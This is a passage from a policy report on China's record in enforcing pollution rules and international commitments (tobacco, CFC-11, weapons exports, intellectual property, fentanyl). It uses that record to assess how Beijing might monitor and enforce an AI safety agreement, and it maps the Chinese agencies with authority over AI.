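Officials' career incentives explain much of this gap. It appeared only after 2003, when Beijing began to tie promotion to water-quality readings. An unwritten rule bars city leaders from promotion once they reach 57, and the gap was small and statistically insignificant where the city's Party secretary was near or past that age. The gap was larger around automatic stations than around those where technicians took readings by hand, probably because officials who could alter the manual readings had less need to clean the river.

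Beijing's choice of pollutant also mattered. Its main target was chemical oxygen demand (COD), a general measure of organic pollution in water. Chen, Kahn and colleagues write in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that this gave officials on the Yangtze little reason to reduce more harmful pollutants, such as petroleum.

Companies also exploited gaps in monitoring. Zhao and Yuan (2026), in *Pollution in the Rain*, matched rainfall records with daily readings from 147 automatic stations between 2014 and 2019. Heavy rain diluted pollution where there was little industry upstream, as expected, but chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of water pollution, rose where there were many polluting factories upstream. Zhao and Yuan conclude that factories stored untreated waste in tanks and released it when rain would keep the concentration below the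 level that triggers an inspection. They estimate the hidden discharges at 75,000 tons a year, equal to 43 percent of the reduction in industrial COD that Beijing had planned for 2016 to 2020.

Beijing sends teams of inspectors to audit local governments for about a month at a time. Discharges during rain dropped sharply while the inspectors were there, but returned to their old level within a month after they left.

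### Complaints from the public

China also measures pollution at its source, using sensors that record hourly emissions at 24,620 major plants. These plants produce more than 75 percent of industrial emissions, and provincial websites publish the readings. Yet more than a third of the plants broke a standard in 2019. The law leaves punishment to local regulators. Before they can impose a heavy penalty, they must confirm a violation on site and usually find a second one on a later visit.

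For *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2022), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues joined a few of these inspections. Almost all the large firms had the equipment they needed to comply, but they sometimes chose to turn it off to save on running costs, and regulators often let them.

The researchers then ran an eight-month experiment to test whether complaints would change this. They randomly divided the plants into three groups. When a plant in the largest group broke a standard, a volunteer complained privately to the regulator or the firm. For the second group, a volunteer posted nearly the same words publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and tagged the local regulator. Volunteers did not complain about the third group. They responded to nearly 3,000 violations.

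According to the 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement*, public complaints cut violations by more than 60 percent compared with no complaint and lowered sulphur dioxide concentrations in emissions by 12 percent. Private complaints cut violations by 25 percent.

Regulators seem to have responded because the complaints were public. The researchers paid a company to add "likes" and "shares" to half of the posts, which raised the average from fewer than one to about ten. Regulators were 40 percent more likely to reply to these posts and nearly 65 percent more likely to investigate on site. Ten is a small number, but environmental officials said that several bureau directors had lost their jobs because of unrest over pollution. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints made regulators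 worry more about unrest and less about economic growth.

Regulators might have dealt with these complaints by neglecting other plants. To test this, the researchers varied the share of plants subject to complaints, setting it at 95 percent in some cities and 70 percent in others. Plants that drew no complaints did not pollute more in the cities with the higher share, and may have polluted slightly less.

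But the volunteers were complaining about pollution, which Beijing had invited the public to do. It had opened a national pollution hotline in 2006 and later ordered local bureaus to set up social media accounts. The experiment cannot show that complaints would work on a subject that Beijing prefers to keep quiet.

### Paralysis and overcompliance under Xi

Xi's centralization was meant to close such gaps. In 2022 the political scientist Jessica Teets surveyed 1,500 local officials in 28 provinces (*Paralysis versus Obedience*, 2024). Under pressure from above, 37.6 percent said they would fully carry out a policy they knew would harm their community, 46.3 percent would try to adjust it, and 16.1 percent would try not to carry it out in full. The question was hypothetical, and officials who distrusted the survey had reason to exaggerate their obedience, so the share who would try to adjust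 a harmful policy or avoid fully carrying it out could be higher than 62 percent.

Officials also reported spending 40 percent of their working time on written reports to their superiors. Teets explains this as self-protection. Officials once knew to put economic growth first, but they now have many conflicting targets, and superiors punish mistakes more often. It is safer to wait for a direct order and then document every step. During Xi's campaign against poverty, for example, local officials carefully collected forms, signatures and photographs, while village cadres complained that the paperwork kept them from helping poor households.

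Beijing has tried to punish inaction too. Teets cites a count of 119,224 officials punished in 2020, including 50,527 for shirking their duties. But harsher enforcement may only lead officials to produce more paperwork. Officials have also become more cautious about trying new policies, and the number of provincial pilot programmes fell from around 500 in 2010 to about 70 in 2016.

When Beijing makes its priority unmistakable, officials can over-enforce it. During the clean-air campaign, governments closed or demolished factories across whole areas, including some that had obeyed the pollution standards. Van der Kamp, in *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023), calls this "blunt force regulation" and regards it as a sign of weakness. After two years of fieldwork, she concluded that it was meant more to frighten officials into obeying Beijing than to frighten polluters into meeting standards. It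 is also much easier to check that a factory has closed than that it treats its waste every night. The closures helped clean the air in almost all Chinese cities, but at what van der Kamp calls an immense social and economic cost.

### Whether the same methods would work for AI

In these studies, officials enforced rules better when superiors could measure the result, when data reached Beijing automatically, when their own careers depended on it, and when outsiders complained publicly. None of the studies covered AI, where some of these conditions would be easier to create than others.

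There are so few frontier developers that Beijing could keep inspectors at each one all year instead of withdrawing them after a month. That would also make Beijing less dependent on local officials, who were responsible for many of the failures in pollution control.

The size of AI companies could help or hinder local enforcement. The river stations had a clear effect only on firms with at least 50 employees, which fits Chinese governments' general tendency to concentrate on large firms. Leading AI developers would therefore be unlikely to escape attention. But state-owned firms near the stations showed no significant loss of productivity, perhaps because they had more bargaining power over local governments. This result is uncertain because the sample included few state-owned firms. A private AI company that brings a city growth and prestige might have similar power.

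A good target would be harder to find. Beijing could count the models that companies submit for testing, but the count would not show how dangerous the models were. It could count reported incidents, but that would reward underreporting, as in Wuhan. A score on a test of cyberattack ability would be more informative, but a developer whose model narrowly failed would be tempted to cheat, like a city with an index of 101. Regulators could not easily detect cheating as Ghanem and Zhang did, from years of daily readings, because there are too few frontier models for a break in the scores to stand out. Developers might also neglect any danger that the test left out, as officials on the Yangtze neglected petroleum.

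Automatic data would help with some commitments more than others. Meters can record a data centre's electricity use, and software can log how long its chips run, so a limit on training could be monitored much as sensors monitor pollution. But no instrument can measure what a finished model can do. People have to design the tests, run them and interpret the results, and they could skew their findings at each step, much as local bureaus once did with air quality. A limit on training would demand more of China than a testing rule, but Beijing might find it easier to check whether companies were complying.

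Beijing could easily create career incentives by adding AI safety to the targets of the few city leaders whose cities have frontier developers. Those leaders would still want the companies to grow. Judging by Teets's survey, some might respond by collecting thick files on safety tests without asking whether the tests were any good.

Public complaints would probably help least. Anyone in China can look up a factory's emissions, but people outside an AI company can't see a dangerous ability in a model it hasn't released. Complaints would have to come from employees, rival companies or researchers, and officials have less reason to fear that these groups will cause unrest. Beijing could give outsiders more information by making companies publish their test results, though the most worrying results are the ones it would most want to keep secret.

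If ordinary enforcement failed, Beijing could still order every AI developer to stop work, as it has closed whole districts of factories. But this would not recall the models they had already released, whereas closing a factory ends its emissions at once.

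## How China carried out earlier international commitments

Beijing made its pollution rules for its own purposes. When it makes a promise to other countries, foreign governments may press it to comply and may notice failures that local officials would rather hide. China's handling of five earlier commitments gives some idea of how much difference this makes. The commitments concern tobacco, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, exports of weapons technology, intellectual property and the synthetic opioid fentanyl.

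### Tobacco

China signed the World Health Organization's tobacco convention in 2003 and ratified it in 2005. The treaty requires its members to protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places. The members later adopted guidelines that gave each country five years to do so, which for China meant January 2011.

The State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, which regulates the cigarette industry, had the most to lose. *Trends in Disease Burden Attributable to Tobacco in China, 1990–2017* describes it as effectively the same organisation as the China National Tobacco Corporation, the country's dominant cigarette maker. The company generated about $244 billion in profit and tax in 2025, roughly 7 percent of national government revenue, according to World Trade Scanner's *China Smoking Habit Fuels Government Revenue*.

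China nevertheless gave the monopoly a role in carrying out the treaty. In 2007 it set up a coordinating group of eight government bodies, including the monopoly and the Ministry of Health. The NDRC led the group at first, and MIIT took over in 2008. MIIT also supervises the monopoly, so for ten years the same ministry was responsible for both the cigarette industry and a treaty meant to reduce smoking. The National Health Commission has led the group since 2018.

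In 2014 the State Council's legislative office published draft rules for a national ban on smoking in public places. The government did not adopt them, mostly because the state tobacco monopoly objected, according to *Subnational smoke-free laws in China*.

By May 2024, 254 Chinese cities had some kind of regulation on smoking in public places, but there was still no unified national law, according to The World of Chinese's *Is China Finally Moving Toward Smoke-Free Public Places*. Some of the local rules are weak. Shenyang's regulation, which took effect in 2021, allows smoking rooms in restaurants, hotels and entertainment venues, according to Knowledge Action Portal's *Smoke-free legislation and enforcement in China*. Only 46 cities ban smoking in all eight kinds of public place that the WHO lists. *Textual analysis of 38 Chinese subnational tobacco control regulations against FCTC* puts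 their population at about 239 million, or 17 percent of the country. The government's target for 2030 is 80 percent.

The laws and sales figures that show this failure are public. The tobacco company sold 77 billion packs of cigarettes in 2000 and 127 billion in 2014, according to *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption*. The smoking rate among people aged 15 and over fell from 28.1 percent in 2010 to 23.2 percent in 2024, according to official data reported by Newsgd, but cigarette sales kept growing.

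Xi promised Bill Gates in 2012 that he would "do something about tobacco", according to Financial Radars' *Xi's Anti-Smoking Pledge Flops as China's Tobacco Profits Soar* (2026). But the state tobacco monopoly has since become more powerful. It now also regulates e-cigarettes, an arrangement that *Do China's e-cigarette control policies work* calls a fundamental conflict of interest.

China's failure to pass a national smoking ban looks mostly like a choice. Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen have all passed comprehensive bans, so Chinese governments can restrict smoking when they want to. The tobacco monopoly could block a national ban only because the country's leaders let it, and the state stood to lose a lot of money if they overruled it.

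### The ozone treaty and CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol required China to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. China reported that it had closed its CFC plants in 2007. A fund that richer countries pay into had promised $150 million for the closures. The environment ministry led the work and had no industry of its own to protect. Small foam manufacturers stood to lose money because the legal substitutes cost more.

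Scientists discovered the violation by measuring the air. CFC-11 breaks down very slowly, so they can calculate how fast its concentration should fall if nobody makes more. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25 percent, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in the upper atmosphere could have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise.

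Those measurements came from stations too remote to show which country was responsible. Matthew Rigby and colleagues therefore used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to China to record short peaks when the wind blows from industrial areas. They used weather data to trace the air to its source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and most of it came from in and around Shandong and Hebei. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest of the global rise.

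In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London-based campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11. A factory owner in Shandong told *The New York Times* that he had chosen it because it was cheaper.

China's environment ministry disputed how common the use of CFC-11 was. It inspected more than a thousand companies and said that only about ten had been using the gas. But it also closed illegal production sites and stationed inspectors at plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11.

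Two studies published in 2021 found that global emissions then dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, less than before the illegal production began. The measurements cannot show which of the ministry's actions worked, or whether the bad publicity alone scared producers into stopping. Researchers now use the same method inside China. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* tracks carbon tetrachloride emissions using measurements from two sites in Zhejiang province, which detect emissions from much of eastern China better than the station on Jeju does.

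Before 2018, the state probably failed to stop the emissions because it lacked the capacity. Small workshops were hard to find, and there is no good evidence that leaders in Beijing knew how much gas the workshops were releasing. But emissions later fell quickly, which suggests that the state could have stopped them earlier if it had looked harder.

### Nuclear and missile exports

China once sold weapons technology as a matter of policy. In late 1979 the State Council told its ministries to start selling surplus goods abroad to earn foreign currency, according to a US intelligence estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China: Nuclear and Missile Proliferation* (2026). Over the next two decades China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and exported missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

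China began to make nonproliferation commitments in the 1990s. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and promised the United States that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports. In 1996 it pledged not to help nuclear facilities that international inspectors did not monitor.

The defence companies stood to lose sales. The Foreign Ministry earned nothing from those sales but had to deal with the diplomatic damage, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. For a long time the ministry was the weaker side. When China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia in 1988, the ministry tried to change the deal, but senior leaders overruled it for fear of losing the money, according to a former ministry official.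 In 1997 the ministry set up a small arms control department, which became the centre of a growing group of specialists. The department expanded even while the rest of the government was cutting staff.

Much of the change came from one scandal. In 1995 a Chinese company sold ring magnets, which are used in machines for enriching uranium, to an institute in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The sale became public in 1996. *Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros, 2005), a RAND Corporation study that drew on conversations with Chinese officials, reports that the case showed them how weak their controls were. Until then the nuclear industry had largely decided for itself what to export. Chinese diplomats had assured the Americans that there were internal lists of controlled goods, but had refused to show them the lists.

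China issued its first public regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997, shortly before a summit in Washington. The United States had made them a condition for putting a dormant nuclear cooperation agreement into effect. China also promised not to start new nuclear cooperation with Iran and cancelled a plant there that would have made the gas used in uranium enrichment.

Medeiros found that China wrote rules more quickly when a treaty spelled out what they had to cover. The Chemical Weapons Convention required detailed export controls, and China issued them before it ratified the treaty in 1997. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not specifically require such regulations, and China kept using internal controls for years after joining. China would therefore probably do more to carry out an AI agreement that named the regulations it had to pass than a general promise to develop AI responsibly.

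Missile controls took longer, partly because Beijing linked them to American arms sales to Taiwan. China promised missile export rules in November 2000 and issued them in August 2002. In the meantime, companies made use of China's narrow existing commitment, which covered only the 1987 version of the missile guidelines and not the list of controlled parts and technologies. Gill and Medeiros explain that Chinese companies could help Iran build a missile with a range of 180 kilometres without technically breaking a promise, although the same technology might be useful for longer-range missiles.

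Enforcement was much weaker than the rules. The Ministry of Commerce ran the licensing system, but its main job was to promote trade. In 2005 the division that reviewed sensitive exports had eight to ten employees, many of them recent graduates, while the equivalent American bureau had a few hundred. Customs officers at Dandong, on the North Korean border, had no X-ray machines for vehicles. Some state arms companies had the same rank as a ministry, so officials could not easily demand to see their records.

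China relied mostly on foreign intelligence agencies to learn of illegal shipments. In 2003, acting on an American tip, it stopped a shipment to North Korea of a chemical used to extract plutonium from spent nuclear fuel. In May 2004 it announced fines for two companies that had exported missile technology without permission, the first time it had made such penalties public.

Violations of China's nonproliferation commitments continue. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to US officials, the Chinese government has stopped transferring nuclear and missile technology itself, but that Chinese companies still supply Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. In 2022 the United States asked Beijing to investigate missile-related cases, most of which remained unresolved the following year. Iran Watch (2026), a newsletter on Iran's weapons programmes, lists repeated shipments of missile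 propellant ingredients from China. A white paper from China's State Council Information Office (2025) includes a list of the country's nonproliferation laws.

Most of the evidence comes from the US government, which rarely publishes the details. Lyle Goldstein of the think tank Defense Priorities told Stars and Stripes that the trade may well be going on without Beijing's approval.

Medeiros could not tell in 2005 whether enforcement was weak because China lacked political will, resources or both. A shortage of staff was a good explanation then, but it is less convincing now. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that when a government neglects such a problem for 20 years, "over time it becomes a choice". China has also shown that it can control exports its leaders care about. In 2025 its licensing rules for rare-earth metals held up production at factories in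 several countries.

### Trade rules and intellectual property

When China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, it agreed to meet minimum standards for protecting patents, copyrights and trademarks, and to enforce them. It revised its main intellectual property laws to comply. Passing these laws was fairly easy because the central government controlled the drafting and the losses would come later. Those losses would fall on counterfeiters and on the local governments that depended on them for jobs and taxes. These local governments also usually paid the officials responsible for raiding the counterfeiters' factories.

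No single agency was in charge of enforcing intellectual property rights. Separate offices dealt with patents, copyrights and trademarks. Most cases never reached a court. In 2003 officials handled 51,851 trademark and counterfeiting cases administratively and turned only 96 of them over to the courts. Counterfeiters who expected a fine at worst could treat it as a business expense.

In *The Politics of Piracy* (2005), Andrew Mertha, whose work on dams appears above, found that years of foreign pressure through negotiations between governments had changed China's patent and copyright laws but had done little for their enforcement. Trademark owners did better by working inside China, where they hired private investigators to collect evidence and take it to local agencies. Two of these agencies, one for commerce and one for product quality, both claimed authority over counterfeits and competed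 for cases, so a company could go to whichever was more willing to act. Fragmentation helped enforcement in this case because the agencies wanted the work and the trademark owners had paid for the investigations.

In testimony to a US congressional commission, Mertha (2006) argued that Washington had worked closely with China's legal system but had largely ignored the administrative agencies, which could be far more powerful.

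More raids do not necessarily mean less piracy. In *Piracy and the state*, Dimitrov (2009) compared all the ways of enforcing intellectual property rights in China and found that copyrights and trademarks were enforced often but poorly, while patents were enforced less often but better. If Dimitrov is right, the competition between agencies that Mertha describes may have produced many quick raids but few lasting closures.

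Foreign companies could easily detect infringement by buying the fakes, but it was harder to prove that China had broken its WTO obligations. The United States filed a complaint in 2007, and in 2009 a WTO panel ruled against parts of China's copyright law and customs rules. But the panel also found that the United States had not proved that China's thresholds for criminal prosecution were too high. In 2010, China amended the provisions that the panel had ruled against. The central government could do this without changing how any city treated counterfeiters.

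A summary of Mertha's book by WashU (2005), where Mertha then worked, attributes the problem to the central government's inability to enforce its laws. That is probably right about local protection. But the leaders also decided how much counterfeiting counted as a crime and how heavily to judge mayors on it, so they were partly responsible for the weak enforcement. Both books are also old, and Chinese companies now own many more patents and brands than they did then, which gives Beijing a stronger interest of its own in enforcement.

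### Fentanyl and its precursors

In 2016 and 2017, 97 percent of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from shipments to the United States came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). China already controlled fentanyl, but chemists could alter the molecule slightly to make an uncontrolled drug. The first Trump administration pressed Beijing to close this loophole.

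China did so in May 2019, when the Ministry of Public Security and two health agencies banned unlicensed fentanyl-related substances as a class. The ban defined the class by chemical structure, so a new variant would be illegal as soon as somebody made it. Direct shipments to the United States almost stopped. The rule threatened few legitimate businesses, because only five Chinese companies had permission to make fentanyl medicines. China produced about 85 kilograms of bulk fentanyl for medical use in 2023, according to official figures cited in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), testimony to the US Congress.

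Traffickers adapted by moving production to Mexico and buying the ingredients, known as precursors, from China. Precursors are much harder to control because many have ordinary uses in medicines, pesticides or plastics, and traffickers can switch to a substitute when a government restricts one. Sellers also advertise online and label their shipments falsely. The commitment became more complicated for Beijing too because it now affected a large legal industry.

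China tended to introduce new controls after high-level diplomacy. After Xi met President Biden in November 2023, the two countries set up a working group, and in September 2024 China placed seven more substances under control. In February 2025 President Trump imposed a tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl. That June, days after the US ambassador met China's public security minister, China announced controls on two important fentanyl precursors. Its foreign ministry called this an "independent measure" (Free Malaysia Today, *China takes action on key US fentanyl demands*, 2025).

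In November 2025, after a summit in South Korea, China began requiring licences to export 13 drug precursors to the United States, Mexico and Canada. Five agencies issued the rule, including the commerce ministry, the police ministry and customs (WorldECR, 2025). They added three chemicals in May 2026 and more in September, each time around a meeting between Trump and Xi. The US Supreme Court had struck down the fentanyl tariffs in February 2026, so they cannot explain these additions. The summits may have mattered more, though Trump still had other ways to put pressure on Chinese trade.

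It is much less clear what happened after the chemicals went on the lists. Chinese police said in May 2026 that they had solved 29 cases and detained 157 suspects since the start of 2025, according to MLex's *China highlights drug crackdown as Trump presses Beijing on fentanyl precursors* (2026). In 2024, China arrested employees of a chemical company that the United States had indicted, and dissolved the company. But Liu found little public evidence that the controls had regularly led to refused licences, customs seizures and prosecutions. The State Department called enforcement "uneven and opaque" in 2025.

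Government agencies may also have worked against each other. NPR's *Critics wary as China promises tighter fentanyl controls* (2024) reported that investigators for a US House committee had published evidence that Chinese agencies subsidised precursor exports. Chinese officials denied this. Yates (2026) testified at the same hearing as Liu that China had taken no public action on American concerns about tax rebates for these exports.

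American deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024 and, provisionally, to about 37,400 in 2025. Some drug policy researchers think a supply shock contributed to the decline, possibly because of Chinese controls on precursors. The US Drug Enforcement Administration reports that some Chinese companies seem reluctant to sell controlled precursors abroad and that many producers in Mexico may be short of them. But treatment, overdose-reversing drugs and events inside the Mexican cartels could explain much of the decline. Liu considers the supply shock plausible but unproven.

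China's failures on fentanyl come from both choice and limited capacity. The timing of the controls suggests that Beijing decides when to act partly according to its relations with Washington. But even a determined government would struggle to keep up with sellers who can change their product, company name and shipping route.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who had to change | Interest of the lead agency | Outside detection | Leaders' attention | Result |
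|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | One state monopoly, then cities and businesses | Against compliance until 2018, because MIIT also supervised the monopoly | Easy, from public laws and sales | Low, despite Xi's promise | No national smoking ban |
| CFC-11 | A few producers and many small foam makers | In favour | Accurate, but years late | High after 2018 | Large violation, then a quick fall |
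| Nuclear and missile exports | State arms companies, later many smaller traders | Divided between trade promotion and control | Foreign intelligence | High when relations with Washington depended on it | State transfers ended, company sales continue |
| Intellectual property | Many factories, markets and local governments | Varied by agency, and often weaker than local interests | Easy for fake goods, harder for treaty breaches | Higher for laws than for enforcement | Better laws, poor enforcement in the 2000s |
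| Fentanyl | Few legal producers for the drug, a large industry for precursors | In favour for the police, mixed for trade agencies | Good for direct shipments, poorer for precursors | High around summits | Direct shipments almost ended, precursor trade continues |

The number of people who had to change their behaviour does not predict very well whether China carried out a commitment. Controlling CFC-11 involved scattered workshops, while tobacco control involved a single state monopoly, yet the monopoly successfully resisted. Its wealth and its place inside the government mattered more.

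Outside detection helped most when leaders already had a reason to act. Everyone could see that China had no national smoking ban, but its leaders faced few consequences for it. The CFC-11 findings embarrassed China over a treaty it generally supported, and it had little to lose by stopping the production. Because detection and attention rose together in that case, it is unclear how much each contributed.

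Five cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and they are not a random sample. They are well known partly because something went wrong, so they leave out commitments that China kept without incident and violations that nobody noticed. The best evidence on export licensing and intellectual property predates Xi's rule. In every case except tobacco, foreigners could examine something physical, such as air, magnets, handbags or drugs, which they could not do with an unreleased AI model.

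A lack of staff becomes a less convincing explanation for a failure the longer the failure lasts, as export licensing showed. Foreign governments could therefore learn a good deal from how Beijing responded to the first breach of an AI agreement, especially if it gave regulators more staff and more power over the companies involved.

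## Which Chinese bodies have authority over AI

Tobacco control failed in China partly because the agencies in charge had a stake in selling cigarettes, so it matters which agency would be responsible for a commitment on AI. China has no national AI law that assigns that responsibility, and at least nine national bodies have some say over AI.

### How outsiders can tell who is in charge

The best public evidence of which agencies have authority over AI is the list of those that sign each rule. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) collects these lists. Four agencies signed the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online: the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). The first three also signed the 2022 rules on deepfakes. In April 2023 the CAC alone published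 draft rules on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Six other agencies joined it in signing the final version in July, with the NDRC listed second.

Sheehan's history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, treats the second place of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) among the signatories as a sign of power, because the order of signatures affects agencies' budgets and officials' careers. But the ministries in his lists appear in the same relative order every time, which suggests that the order follows protocol. The NDRC's decision to sign at all is probably more significant, since it had signed none of the earlier rules.

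Interviews can show who wrote a rule or who objected to it, which signatures can't, but they are harder to check. Sheehan's 2026 guide to China's AI agencies draws partly on what people in China told him, and he calls some of it informed speculation. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to study a single organisation, so its account of that organisation is the most detailed.

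In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu examined laws, industry codes and company statements on protecting children online and controlling content. They found that companies and social groups had helped shape the rules, and they reject the common view that the state runs the system alone. But their document-based method can't reveal private arguments between ministries, and neither topic is close to frontier AI.

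Official statements are reliable evidence of what an agency wants to be responsible for, but weaker evidence of what it actually controls.

### The main agencies and their patrons

The table covers the eight bodies most likely to matter for an AI safety agreement. "Patron" here means the senior leader or Party commission above an agency. A patron can promote the agency's proposals or settle its disputes. The safety interests listed for the last four bodies are inferred from their mandates.

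| Body | Mandate | Main instruments | Patron | Interest in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Regulating online content and AI | Binding rules, model registration, standards from TC260 | Cai Qi, chair of the Party's cyberspace commission | Political content first, now also cyberattacks and loss of control |
| NDRC | Planning the economy and coordinating AI policy | Plans, funding, computing infrastructure | Vice Premier He Lifeng, with links to Ding Xuexiang and Premier Li Qiang | Managing risks without slowing growth |
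| MIIT | Industrial uses of AI | Industry standards, testing by its academy CAICT, ethics reviews | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Dependable products that people control |
| MOST | Research strategy | Research funding, advice to leaders | Ding Xuexiang, chair of the Party's science commission | Long-term risks |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI diplomacy | Negotiations, led by its arms control department | Central Foreign Affairs Commission | China's influence over international rules |
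| Ministry of Public Security | Policing | Criminal investigations, co-signing rules | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Fraud and other crimes that use AI |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence | Testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Attacks on China and leaks of secrets |
| Ministry of Commerce | Trade | Export controls | State Council, where He Lifeng leads on economic relations with the United States | Small, unless an agreement covers trade in chips or models |

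The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most experience of turning a political concern into a binding rule. According to Sheehan (2023), it first persuaded the Party's Central Committee that a subject needed regulation, then drafted a rule with help from experts at institutes under other ministries. It then asked those ministries to co-sign the rule, which gave them a reason to help enforce it. Xi set the general direction and could have stopped any rule he disliked, but Sheehan saw no sign that he had dictated the details.

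The CAC's interest in extreme risks is recent. In 2025, its standards committee TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT published the AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, a long list of risks that includes loss of human control. TC260 is now using the list to decide which technical standards to write. According to Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a newer version warns that AI may develop in a "self-accelerating" way. But the framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

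The NDRC has more money and better connections. It runs AI+, a State Council programme to spread AI through the economy, and helps plan China's network of computing centres. He Lifeng led the NDRC before he became vice premier, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie leads it now. These ties would help the NDRC get an agreement approved, or resist one that left its computing centres idle.

MIIT promotes the AI industry and employs many of the people who understand the technology. Experts from CAICT, its research academy, have worked closely with the CAC on AI rules, so the two agencies depend on each other. Singer and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments published by an industry alliance under MIIT's guidance. In March 2026 MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, put special emphasis on safety and said that AI must remain under human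 control, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led China's early AI policy. It was probably the main author of the 2017 national AI plan, and its expert committees wrote the first ethical principles. In 2023 the Party revived its Central Science and Technology Commission and made MOST the commission's office. This gave the ministry direct access to Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, but it has since played a smaller role in writing rules. MOST could therefore help convince leaders that a danger is real, but it would rely on other agencies to act.

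SAMR, which regulates markets and oversees national standards, has been expanding its role in AI. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), it has led work on 78 international AI standards and helped write an international guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and tampering with a model's training. The guideline overlaps with TC260's work on AI risks, although it is for international use.

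### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The CAC's April 2023 draft rules would have made developers responsible for the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. No developer could have met that standard, because they train chatbots on text from millions of websites. The draft would also have required chatbots' answers to be true and accurate, but every chatbot sometimes makes things up.

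Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Companies lobbied more quietly, especially Baidu, which had released a chatbot to a limited number of users the month before. The final rules adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. For example, developers had to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their data instead of guaranteeing it. TC260 later drafted detailed security requirements, which were still burdensome but made it clearer how to comply.

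The critics had a strong economic argument. Growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles.

According to Sheehan, China's leadership reconsidered the balance between control and growth after ChatGPT appeared, and apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. The leadership never announced this. One version Sheehan heard is that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group of several agencies, but he couldn't confirm it. It is unclear how well the coordination works.

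The NDRC can slow other agencies down through reviews it has promoted, which check whether a new regulation fits the government's economic policy and how it might affect business confidence. These reviews could be used against a costly AI safety rule. However, no public evidence shows that the NDRC demanded the changes to the CAC's draft, and the scholars, the companies and the weak economy may be enough to explain them.

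The dispute took three months, much less than the bargaining model would predict for a rule that affected so many interests. The controls it weakened covered content and data, not dangerous abilities. But an AI agreement could meet similar resistance if it delayed the release of new models, and companies might again find an ally in an agency responsible for economic growth.

### Powers that changed hands

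In 2023 Beijing also created the National Data Administration, under the NDRC, to help businesses make more use of data. It took over some powers from the CAC, which had led on data policy but had concentrated on restricting how companies used data. Sheehan suggests that the leadership may have chosen the new body's first director from the CAC as a compromise. If so, the CAC kept some influence over how the new body would use those powers.

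MOST's role shrank in 2025. It had led the early push to require ethics reviews for research in sensitive fields, including AI. It drafted a general policy in 2021, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in 2022, but MIIT led the work of turning the idea into a final regulation in 2025. Some references do not reflect this change, such as the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in China*, which lists MOST as overseeing national AI ethics guidelines.

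The 2023 reorganisation had required MOST to concentrate on strategy and give up some of its other work, which is a simpler explanation for the change in ethics reviews than a defeat in a power struggle. Nobody outside the government seems to know whether MOST objected.

MIIT's interests matter more for AI safety than how it became the supervisor, because it now has a leading role in reviewing the ethics of an industry it is supposed to promote. It had a similar conflict of interest when it coordinated the tobacco treaty while supervising the cigarette monopoly. The conflict is weaker with AI because MIIT doesn't own the AI companies or get comparable revenue from them, but stopping an important project after a review would still work against the ministry's main goal.

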